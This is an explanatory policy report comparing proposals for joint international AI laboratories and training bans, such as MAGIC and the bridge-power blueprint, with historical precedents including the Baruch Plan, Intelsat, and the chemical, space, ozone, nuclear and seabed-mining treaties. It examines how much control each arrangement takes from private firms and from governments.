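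Companies would still have had plenty to do. The board left open medical and scientific uses, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which could not be used in a bomb without further purification. The Authority's plants would generate power while making that fuel, about a kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe reactors, so about half of all atomic power could be competitive. The Authority would license the safe work, but it would probably deal with governments and leave them to deal with their own companies. The board did not settle how to compensate people whose uranium the Authority took over.

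Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities and otherwise as little interference as possible with private business. He also warned that the public had overrated denaturing as a safety measure. This was a problem for firms hoping to sell atomic power, because the competitive part of the industry depended on denatured fuel. If that fuel proved easy to purify, the Authority would have had to take over more of the industry. Baruch and the board both expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move.

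### Why the plan failed

The American and Soviet governments could not agree on who should make the first concession. Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States disposed of its bombs. Under his plan, foreign geologists might have surveyed Soviet uranium while the United States still had the world's only atomic weapons. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards, which would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check that Moscow was not building a bomb. Baruch also insisted that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and Gromyko refused to give up the veto.

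According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets never showed any intention of negotiating seriously, and American officials never considered concessions on the overall plan. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which introduces a collection of Soviet documents, adds that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). The vote did not change the Soviet position, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

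Private industry had little to do with this, because the US government owned the country's bomb plants and nobody was yet selling nuclear power. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years from 1944 to 1951, found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical".

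An AI monopoly would meet the same resistance from governments as the failed plan to centralize nuclear weapons, and some of the world's most valuable companies would probably fight it too. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Nuclear policy went that way when the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and private companies could run reactors under its safeguards.

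### One laboratory for the whole world

The closest AI equivalent of the Baruch Plan is the one Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Under their proposal, only one highly secure facility could train models above a set amount of compute. A treaty would outlaw all other advanced AI development, and members would share the benefits. They argue that testing a model after training is too late, because dangerous abilities could appear during training.

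The proposed threshold is 10^24 operations, the same as the cap in the draft superintelligence treaty, so companies would have to stop training frontier models. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would pass it in a day. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud. The threshold would fall as better algorithms got more out of the same compute, making some work that was legal for companies illegal. The line between permitted and prohibited work would shift, as in the 1946 plan, but only to expand the monopoly.

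Hausenloy and colleagues would enforce the ban mainly through cloud companies, which they say already track the size of training runs. That is too optimistic, because rental records do not show whether a customer is training a model or running one. Google is both a cloud company and a frontier developer, so it would also be policing itself.

The monopoly argument is also weaker for AI. Under the Baruch Plan, opening a uranium mine would have been a violation in its own right. Under MAGIC, a building full of AI chips would still be legal, because companies would need it to run existing models. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, and the monopoly was meant to remove that problem. For the 1946 argument to apply in full, the consortium would have to control the chips too. Hausenloy and colleagues propose some of that control, through a directory of chips and through export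 controls against countries that stay out or break the rules.

The staff would work for the consortium, undergo strict background checks, and sign agreements not to do similar work after they left. They could face prison for leaking secrets. The consortium would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which companies own, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how it would get them or whether it would pay. They also set aside whether governments would agree to the plan, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans.

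*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that restates the proposal, describes the consortium as a way to put dangerous AI under democratic oversight. The companies would stay in private hands and keep their offices, chips and customers, but they would lose the right to do their most advanced work, which would move to an organisation that no single government ran.

### Laboratories that would have to compete

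Most people who call for a "CERN for AI" have something milder in mind. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Belfield explains that particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments pooled their money. The cost of training frontier AI is rising similarly. But CERN displaced no private companies, because none built giant accelerators for profit, so it provides little evidence about how a public laboratory would affect an existing industry.

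The label "CERN for AI" covers very different projects. Some would study only safety, while others would train frontier models. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned "gigafactories" to a CERN for AI. These are very large computing centres that companies as well as scientists could use to train models. A project of that kind would give private developers more computing power.

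*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool computing power, researchers and data so that they need not depend on American or Chinese models. The blueprint does not ban anyone from competing.

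The laboratory's founders would decide whether to license its models, run them centrally or publish them. Appointed managers would lead the work at a few core sites, with considerable freedom under the member states' oversight. Companies in member countries would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models and build products on them, much as businesses rely on public roads and utilities.

A joint laboratory would pose little threat to American developers at first. According to the blueprint, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, but notes that such estimates are rough. The project would also depend on American chips, so the US government could slow it by refusing to export them.

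Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruiting researchers. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and think the project could "call home" many of them. But this figure counts both a Canadian who never left Toronto and one who has spent twenty years in California, and persuading the second to move would take more than a good salary.

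The project could still put pressure on private developers in its member countries. A French company that wanted to train frontier models, such as Mistral, would be competing for chips, staff and public money with a laboratory that its own government partly ran. Abecassis and colleagues expect such companies to concentrate on adapting the shared models, and describe this as a benefit. This would be a commercial choice, since no official could forbid a company to keep training its own frontier models, but the company might feel it had little alternative.

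### First claim on the newest chips

Belfield's plan for a public-private partnership falls between a monopoly and a competitor. The United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would build frontier models together with companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He rejects CERN as a model because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics, and he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers the model of the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies that share the cost.

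The project would start with one pilot model. If that went well, the partners would fund a bigger computing cluster every year or two, and private developers could eventually merge their frontier work into the project. Belfield says governments would not ban anyone from training models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership for a set period.

A developer that stayed outside the partnership could still train smaller models, and could buy each generation of chips once the partnership had moved on to the next. But it would always be one generation behind, so it would struggle to stay at the frontier. If the sales were exclusive, they would restrict frontier training almost as much as a ban. Belfield admits that this would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four leading projects to one.

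Companies that joined would share the profits. He thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. But the US government would make the final decisions, and allies and companies could expect only to be notified and consulted. They could withdraw, though leaving would be of little use if the partnership had the only supply of new chips.

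American security agencies would protect the site, which would be in the United States. Belfield writes that employees might have their finances and private lives vetted, face limits on foreign travel, and work in sealed rooms without windows. A private developer might continue to employ its engineers while officials decided which of them could enter the building, an arrangement close to custody.

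Belfield scored private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and second on security. It came last on feasibility, where private projects came first. The scores are his own judgement, and he does not claim to have settled the question.

### How states let go of Intelsat

Control can also move back to companies. Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Most members took part through their state telephone monopolies, but the United States used Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Members' shares broadly matched their use of the satellites, and Comsat held the largest. It also managed the system at first.

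Intelsat had only a partial monopoly. Members could use a rival international system, but they had to consult Intelsat first to avoid doing it significant economic harm. President Reagan opened the American side to private competitors in 1984, and PanAmSat launched its own satellite in 1988. In 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a new company, whose shares went to the former members' telephone businesses. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving poorer and remote countries.

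States can therefore found a joint enterprise, run it for 37 years and then sell it, as they did with Intelsat. They sold it because private companies had shown that they could provide the same service, and a rival satellite threatened only Intelsat's revenue. Governments that had created an AI laboratory for fear of a catastrophe would find it much harder to give up, since they would see a successful private rival as a danger. Intelsat is a better guide to what might happen to a laboratory that states set up to save money or catch up.

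At Airbus, another of the blueprint's precedents, companies did the work from the start. French, West German and British ministers agreed in 1967 to back a European airliner, and French and German manufacturers formed the consortium in 1970. The partner firms used their own factories and workers to build their sections of each aircraft, and governments lent them much of the development money. In 2001 the partners merged most of the business into a single company, in which France, Germany and Spain still hold shares. Airbus competed with Boeing and eventually overtook it without a treaty barring Boeing from making aircraft.

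### Which design choices take control from firms?

| Project | Is outside work banned? | Who owns the results? | Who runs the site and employs the staff? | What do firms do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (1946 plan) | Yes, if dangerous | The Authority | The Authority | Safe work under licence |
| MAGIC | Yes, above a compute threshold | Not settled; members share the benefits | The consortium | Narrow AI and smaller models |
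| CERN | No | It publishes its research | CERN, with visiting scientists whom universities pay | Supply equipment |
| Bridge-power blueprint | No | The founders decide | Appointed managers, under the member states | Use the models and perhaps supply data |
| Allied partnership | No, but it may get all the newest chips | Not settled; companies share the profits | Companies and officials, with American security | Invest and work as partners or contractors |
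| Intelsat before 2001 | No, but members had to consult it about rivals | The members | Comsat at first, then its own staff | Hold shares and supply satellites |
| Airbus | No | The partner firms | The partner firms | Own it and build the aircraft |

Whether a joint laboratory would replace private developers depends mostly on whether the treaty bans them from training models above a set threshold. Under such a ban, companies could no longer decide to train those models, however the laboratory was owned or staffed. Giving the laboratory exclusive rights to the newest chips would have nearly the same effect without a ban, so a treaty that promised to leave companies free to compete would also need to protect their supply of chips. The law of the sea has a milder precedent in the Enterprise, an international body that could mine the deep seabed alongside private companies.

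Without a ban on private training or control of the chips, a joint laboratory can draw customers and researchers away from private developers but cannot stop them from training models. In that case, ownership of the laboratory's results mainly affects the developers' revenue. If the laboratory published its model weights, it could badly hurt companies that sell access to similar models. A firm that makes hospital software would welcome the release, because it could use a frontier model without paying for one.

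A company that employs a laboratory's staff does not necessarily control its work. The American government owns most of its nuclear weapons laboratories and pays contractors to run them. The contractors hire the scientists, but they do not decide which weapons the country builds. A frontier developer that ran a joint laboratory on similar terms could keep all its employees and still lose control of what they made.

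Voting shares can protect a company much better. The Airbus partners owned the business and decided together which aircraft to build, although they needed government loans to build them. The companies in Belfield's proposal would invest and take profits, but Washington would make the final decisions, leaving them little control.

### What single states would give up

A joint laboratory with a monopoly takes control from governments as well as companies. MAGIC's ban, like the draft superintelligence treaty's cap, would cover states' own projects, so the US government could not escape it by nationalising a developer. The government would also lose much of its influence over new models, such as the power it used to keep Fable 5 off the market, because the most advanced models would belong to an organisation in which the United States was one of many members. Baruch proposed a similar transfer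 in 1946, when he said the United States would hand national control of atomic energy to the Authority in stages.

Countries with no frontier developer would mostly gain. Kenya has no say today in what OpenAI trains, and a seat in the consortium would give it some. Belfield's partnership is much more favourable to the United States. He considers equal votes and votes weighted by funding, but expects the United States to reject both because it could be outvoted. Its allies would help pay for a project in the United States but could only advise on how to run it.

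The laboratory's location also matters because a government could seize it. The 1946 board wanted to spread the Authority's plants among nations, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. Baruch thought that a government which seized one might still need a year to make a bomb. For AI, Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single site in a neutral country such as Singapore, although they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. A government that captured the single site, with the model weights and chips inside, could be using the world's most advanced AI the same day.

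## What did earlier treaties do to private industries?

Joint AI laboratories have only been proposed, but companies in other industries have worked under treaties for decades. Chemical plants have admitted international weapons inspectors since 1997, and treaties also cover rocket launches, refrigerant gases and nuclear power. Private firms still do much of the work in all four industries. The treaties differ mainly in what they let governments find out and forbid.

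### Chemical plants

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War. It then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study for Congress, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains why the industry later changed its mind. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputation. By 1978, when their main trade association began to support a worldwide ban, they no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected better rules if they joined the negotiations early.

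The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also has to cover ordinary factories, because nearly all the ingredients have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a fourth group for other organic chemicals that companies make in bulk.

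The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the plants. The last column of the table shows the number of inspections for 2025, taken from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Group | Example | Commercial use | Yearly output that triggers a report | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Little or none | 100 grams | 11 |
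| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Low to moderate | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | High | 30 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many bulk chemicals | High | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

These 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. The world has tens of thousands of chemical plants, so an ordinary plant will probably go years without an inspection.

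The rules are far tighter for Schedule 1, which covers nerve agents and a few toxins. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits a country to one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against attack. The country must make most of them at a single small site that the state has approved, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. A drug company that wants to make more than 100 grams a year elsewhere needs the state's approval, which amounts to a licence. It may not exceed 10 kilograms, and it must accept inspectors and monitoring instruments in its plant. A medical laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare it.

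The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to companies through their governments. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. States must also declare relevant chemicals and plants each year, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), and they need data from industry to do so. British firms, universities and public bodies supply the data for their country's declarations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Inspectors mainly check that what a plant declared is accurate.

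In the United States, Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* gave the government power to demand reports and access, but it also protected companies in several ways:

- An owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. Wilfully blocking an authorised inspection is illegal.
- An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so a weapons inspection cannot easily become a general check on the plant.
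- Inspectors may not see research, pricing or patent data unless the convention requires it, and no sample may leave the country for analysis.
- A company with credible evidence that an inspector leaked its secrets can claim compensation from the US government, which then has to disprove the claim.
- The president may refuse any inspection that he decides could threaten national security.

The president's veto over inspections protects the state more than it protects companies. If every member had one, any government could shut out inspectors when it had something to hide. National secrets also mattered more than trade secrets in the negotiations. In 1991 the chemical trade associations asked for random inspections of every plant capable of making weapons ingredients, partly to spread the burden more fairly. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that American negotiators first supported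 this and then narrowed it, because it would have opened sensitive military sites to routine visits.

Chemical companies still own their plants, choose their products and keep their profits. Most now have to report to regulators and face a small chance of inspection, which is the lightest form of monitoring on the five-degree scale.

### Rockets and satellites

In the early 1960s governments ran almost everything in space. One exception was Telstar, a communications satellite that AT&T built and paid NASA to launch in 1962. According to the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, the Soviet Union opposed private activity in space, while the United States defended it. The Space Review calls the result an ingenious compromise. Private companies could operate in space, but their governments would be responsible for what they did there.

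That compromise became article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under the text reproduced in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, private activities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", and states are responsible for national activities in space whether a public agency or a company carries them out. A company's conduct in space therefore always counts as the state's own, whereas the general law of state responsibility treats it that way only in special cases. The Liability Convention of 1972 added that the state behind a launch must pay for any damage on the ground, even if nobody was at fault.

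Having to answer for private launch companies did not force governments to take them over. Governments licensed the companies and made them carry much of the financial risk. A 1984 American law requires a licence for private launches, and launch companies must buy up to $500 million of insurance against third-party claims.

Lawyers disagree about whether article VI of the Outer Space Treaty restricts companies where no domestic law does. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, a Mercatus Center working paper, argues that American regulators cannot block a company under article VI alone. The blog Ground Based Space Matters gives the usual reason, that the article does not take effect as domestic law by itself. It may oblige the government to pass a law, but it does not bar a company from doing anything. An opinion piece in SpaceNews takes nearly the opposite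 view and compares private space activity to driving, which a state permits and can stop permitting.

The dispute matters most for new kinds of business. If an American company wanted to land on the Moon and the licensing law covered only its launch, the government would owe other states continuing supervision of the company without a clear power to impose it. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration avoided this problem for Moon Express by approving its planned landing as part of the payload review. A hurried AI treaty could easily leave a similar gap, with a government promising to supervise training runs that its own law did not let it stop.

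Private companies have since overtaken most governments in space. SpaceX launched more than 130 orbital rockets in 2024, about half of the world's total. Companies also gained new rights. American firms lobbied for a 2015 law that legalised space mining, and Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty* lists Luxembourg, Japan and India among the countries that followed with their own laws. The treaty contributed little to this growth, which owed more to cheaper rockets and NASA contracts, but states' duty to authorise and supervise companies did not prevent it. States still have real power over these companies. When a Falcon 9 failed in July 2024, SpaceX could not fly the rocket again for about two weeks, until the regulator agreed.

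### Refrigerant gases

Private companies made the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that cooled refrigerators and filled spray cans. The American government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. The protocol required richer countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve them over the following decade. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

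A national limit has little effect on a company until someone divides it among producers. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1987 rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, gave companies 30 days to report how much of the controlled chemicals they had made, imported and exported in 1986. The agency then gave each producer an allowance based on its 1986 output. For CFC-11, a common refrigerant, eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances* lists baseline allowances of 33.8 million kilograms for DuPont, 23.1 million for Allied-Signal and 21.8 million for Elf Atochem. A 50 per cent cut would have left DuPont with 16.9 million kilograms.

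Companies used up allowances as they made or imported the gases, and could trade them, with some restrictions, at home and with companies in other member countries (Federal Register, 1995). Under this form of licensing, the government set the total and each firm's starting share, while firms decided which factories to run, what to charge and whether to sell allowances to competitors. Scarcity raises prices, so the scheme could have rewarded the companies that had done the damage. Congress took some of that gain by taxing CFCs from 1990.

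The limits soon became a ban. EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* describes a 1992 rule that would have ended production by 2000, and governments later moved the date for CFCs up to 1996. No government took over the CFC business, because the treaty bound states too and the ban left no business to run. DuPont and its rivals replaced CFCs with other products, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

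Governments then restricted the replacements. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* uses the same system of tradable allowances to cut American HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Congress ordered the cut in December 2020, almost two years before the United States ratified the protocol's amendment on HFCs. The treaty therefore committed the country to a cut that its own law already required.

The protocol has also survived cheating by private firms. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, years after production should have stopped, and in 2019 they traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down, and nobody proposed that governments take over chemical plants. But ozone loss builds up over decades, which gave governments time to find the source and act. States would probably be much less patient if they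 feared that one illegal AI model could cause a catastrophe within weeks.

### Nuclear power

The American nuclear industry began under more state control than any treaty has since required. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb) and the plants that produced it. The Baruch Plan would have given much of this power to an international authority, but it failed, and the federal monopoly remained.

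Congress then loosened its hold in two steps. In 1954 it let companies build and run licensed reactors with fuel leased from the government. According to a note to the US Code on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, the United States kept title to the special nuclear material in licensed plants until 1964. Congress ended that rule with an act that President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the most significant change to atomic energy law in ten years. By 1973 companies had to own the fuel for their power reactors.

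Congress did not think it was giving up control. Lyall Johnson, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, points out in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that the act also changed how the commission regulated the material. Another code note on CustomsMobile shows that Congress added a reference to the government's continued ability to make and enforce agreements with other nations on nuclear material. Congress evidently believed that a state could keep such agreements without owning the material.

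The main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whether a ministry or a company holds it. Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Each state signs an agreement with the agency and keeps national accounts of its material. Operators measure and record what they hold, and inspectors compare the records with what is in the plant.

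Nuclear safeguards now cover far more countries than chemical inspections do in a typical year. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to an IAEA report. The agency reports carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 sites in 2024. NEI Magazine explains that the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, have only voluntary arrangements, under which the agency checks selected facilities. American reactor companies therefore face lighter international checks than Japanese ones, although the US regulator supervises them closely.

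One treaty, the Euratom Treaty of 1957, did take ownership. It founded the European nuclear community and made enriched uranium and plutonium in member states the community's property. But it also gave lawful holders an unlimited right to use and consume the material, so power companies carried on much as before. Community ownership was on paper the highest of the five degrees, but the safety rules and inspections affected operators far more.

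Private utilities run reactors today in Japan and the United States, both of which are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When governments have taken over utilities, they have usually done so for reasons other than the treaty. Japan's government acquired a majority of the voting shares in Tepco in 2012, 36 years after Japan joined the treaty, because the company could not pay for the Fukushima disaster by itself.

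### Where state control came from

Monitoring and licensing appear in all four industries, in different proportions. None of the treaties required a government to take custody of a civilian company. The Montreal Protocol set tight limits on private firms and has worked for more than three decades, which is strong evidence that a demanding treaty can work without custody.

Governments often have custody of objects that are themselves weapons. They hold nuclear warheads, and a defence laboratory at Porton Down makes Britain's small permitted stock of Schedule 1 chemicals. But governments usually controlled these items before any treaty limited them, and companies still did some of the manufacturing. A 1987 US-Soviet treaty banning a class of missiles let Soviet inspectors visit two American plants run by private contractors. One plant made missiles and the other made launchers.

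The timing also casts doubt on treaties as the main source of state control. The US government monopolised nuclear material 24 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and allowed private ownership again before governments signed the treaty. The monopoly and the Baruch Plan, an attempted treaty, came from the same fear of the bomb in the same year, so one danger seems to have produced both.

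The treaties themselves did add some state control. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, no American chemical company had to admit foreign weapons inspectors, and the EPA built its allowance system to meet the Montreal Protocol. Both changes shifted power slightly towards the state, over a limited set of decisions. The Outer Space Treaty confirmed that states had a duty to supervise private activity in space when there was hardly any private space industry, so it is hard to say how much control, if any, it took from firms.

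These four cases are not a random sample. All four treaties took effect and lasted, so they leave out those that failed because governments or firms would not accept the controls. Biological weapons are the obvious missing case. The 1972 convention banning them has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added visits to laboratories, partly to protect the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. Much of the evidence here is also American, and the United States is unusually protective of private business.

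Companies also had less to lose from earlier treaties than AI companies would from a cap on frontier training. Chemical manufacturers had already left the weapons business, and DuPont could sell its customers a substitute for CFCs. A training cap would restrict the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only obvious substitute would be smaller models.

### How AI differs

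Nuclear safeguards depend on material that inspectors can weigh. The IAEA assumes that someone could make a first bomb from about eight kilograms of plutonium. If a thief takes that much from a plant, careful accounts should eventually show the loss. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium in AI, but counting them does little once a model has leaked.

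Governments might want tighter control over AI companies than over chemical ones because model weights can be copied. An OPCW inspector who finds an undeclared stock of sarin can have it destroyed, but no inspector can do that with weights that several people have already copied, so a government may insist on guarding them from the start. On the other hand, there are few frontier developers. Two hundred inspections a year cover the chemical industry thinly, but they would allow a visit every two or three weeks to each of the ten biggest AI companies. Such frequent monitoring might make government custody seem less necessary.

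Civil and military uses also overlap more closely in AI than in chemistry. The overlap in the chemical industry is mostly in the ingredients, since thiodiglycol has legitimate buyers and sarin has almost none. Negotiators could therefore put the finished weapons in Schedule 1 and leave most of the industry under lighter rules. A frontier model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker, and negotiators can't list the dangerous capability separately. If a treaty treated the most capable models as chemical negotiators treated sarin, it would restrict what the companies sell to ordinary customers.

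## What does deep seabed mining show about firms working under an international body?

The treaties on chemicals, space, ozone and nuclear power mostly reach companies through their own governments. A firm exploring the deep seabed beyond national limits also needs a government to sponsor it, but it signs a contract directly with an international organisation, the International Seabed Authority. The firm can stay private throughout. This is probably the closest working model of private developers under an international regulator, although the Authority has not yet allowed commercial mining.

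### A contract and a sponsor

Mining companies want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that belongs to no country. Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers this kind of seabed, which the convention calls "the Area". The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) combines Part XI with a 1994 agreement that changed much of it. Article 136 makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 forbids states to claim sovereignty there and anyone to appropriate any part of it. A company can acquire rights to the nodules it brings up only by following Part XI.

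Under Article 153, the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, may work in the Area, and states, state companies and private firms may apply to do so. A firm needs the sponsorship of a member state, and must either have that state's nationality or be effectively controlled by the state or its nationals. The firm submits a plan of work to a commission of experts, and the Authority's Council, made up of 36 member states, decides whether to approve it. An approved plan becomes a contract between the firm and the Authority.

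An exploration contract lasts 15 years, with extensions of up to five years at a time. The Authority may inspect every installation in the Area that a contractor uses. The Council can order a contractor to suspend work to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The contractor gets security of tenure in return, so the Authority can change or end the contract only on grounds that the Convention lists.

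In the terms used for AI, the seabed system is licensing and monitoring by an international body, but the 1994 agreement made licences hard to refuse. If the experts recommend a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. One of these groups consists of four states that have invested heavily in seabed mining, so two of them can prevent a rejection that nearly every other member supports. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, usually 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

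### Half of every site

An applicant must find an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The Authority chooses one part to reserve for developing states or the Enterprise and gives the applicant a contract for the other. Because the applicant does not know which part it will receive, it has good reason to divide the area fairly. The reserved part comes with the applicant's survey data, which would be expensive for a developing state to collect itself.

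The original Convention gave the Enterprise much more than sites. Member states had to pay for its first mine, and private contractors had to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms. The Reagan administration refused to sign, largely because of Part XI, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. Governments then renegotiated. The preamble to the 1994 agreement, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), refers to "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches". The new terms cut the Enterprise back severely:

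- Member states no longer have to finance any of its mines.
- The Authority's secretariat carries out its functions, which consist mainly of studying markets, data and possible joint ventures.
- Its first mines must be joint ventures, under the same obligations as a private contractor's.
- It has to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority may ask contractors to help on commercial terms.
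- The firm that gave up a reserved site has first refusal on any joint venture there. If the Enterprise does not apply to work the site within 15 years, the firm may apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent once it approves another operator's plan for commercial mining, or once a firm applies for a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Council has not approved any commercial plan, so the first condition has not been met. The Enterprise has no mine and no money to open one, and nobody is obliged to fund it. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from RIFS, a sustainability research institute in Potsdam that has followed the negotiations for more than ten years, lists the Enterprise as still in development.

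The concessions attracted Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which all joined within a few years. The 1994 agreement also reserved a Council seat for the United States, as the country with the world's largest economy when the Convention took effect in November 1994. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention and the seat remains unused.

Developing countries started using the reserved areas themselves. Nauru sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) for a reserved site in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and Tonga sponsored one by Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). Both companies now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Nauru, which some 2026 sources call Naoero, has about 12,000 people, and the site it sponsors is roughly 3,500 times as large as its 21 square kilometres of land.

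### What a sponsor answers for

Nauru could not have paid for a major accident and wanted to know how much it might owe. At its suggestion, the Authority's Council put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Eleven judges replied unanimously, as ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011) reports. They found that a sponsor has some duties of its own, whatever its contractor does. The most important are:

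- to help the Authority secure compliance;
- to take a precautionary approach, which means acting on serious environmental threats before the science is certain;
- to apply the best environmental practices;
- to ensure that guarantees are available if the Authority issues an emergency order to protect the sea;
- to give people a way to claim compensation.

The sponsor must also exercise due diligence in making the contractor keep to its contract and the Convention. According to the Chamber, this means a government must pass and enforce laws and regulations, and its environmental rules must be at least as strict as the Authority's. An agreement with the company is not enough by itself. The laws should be in force for as long as the contract is. Nauru passed its law on seabed minerals in 2015, about four years after NORI received its contract.

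A sponsoring state is not liable merely because its contractor commits a breach. It is liable only if it failed in one of its own duties, damage occurred, and the failure is proven to have caused the damage. A state that took "all necessary and appropriate measures" is not liable for a contractor's breach, but this defence does not apply if the state neglected its direct duties.

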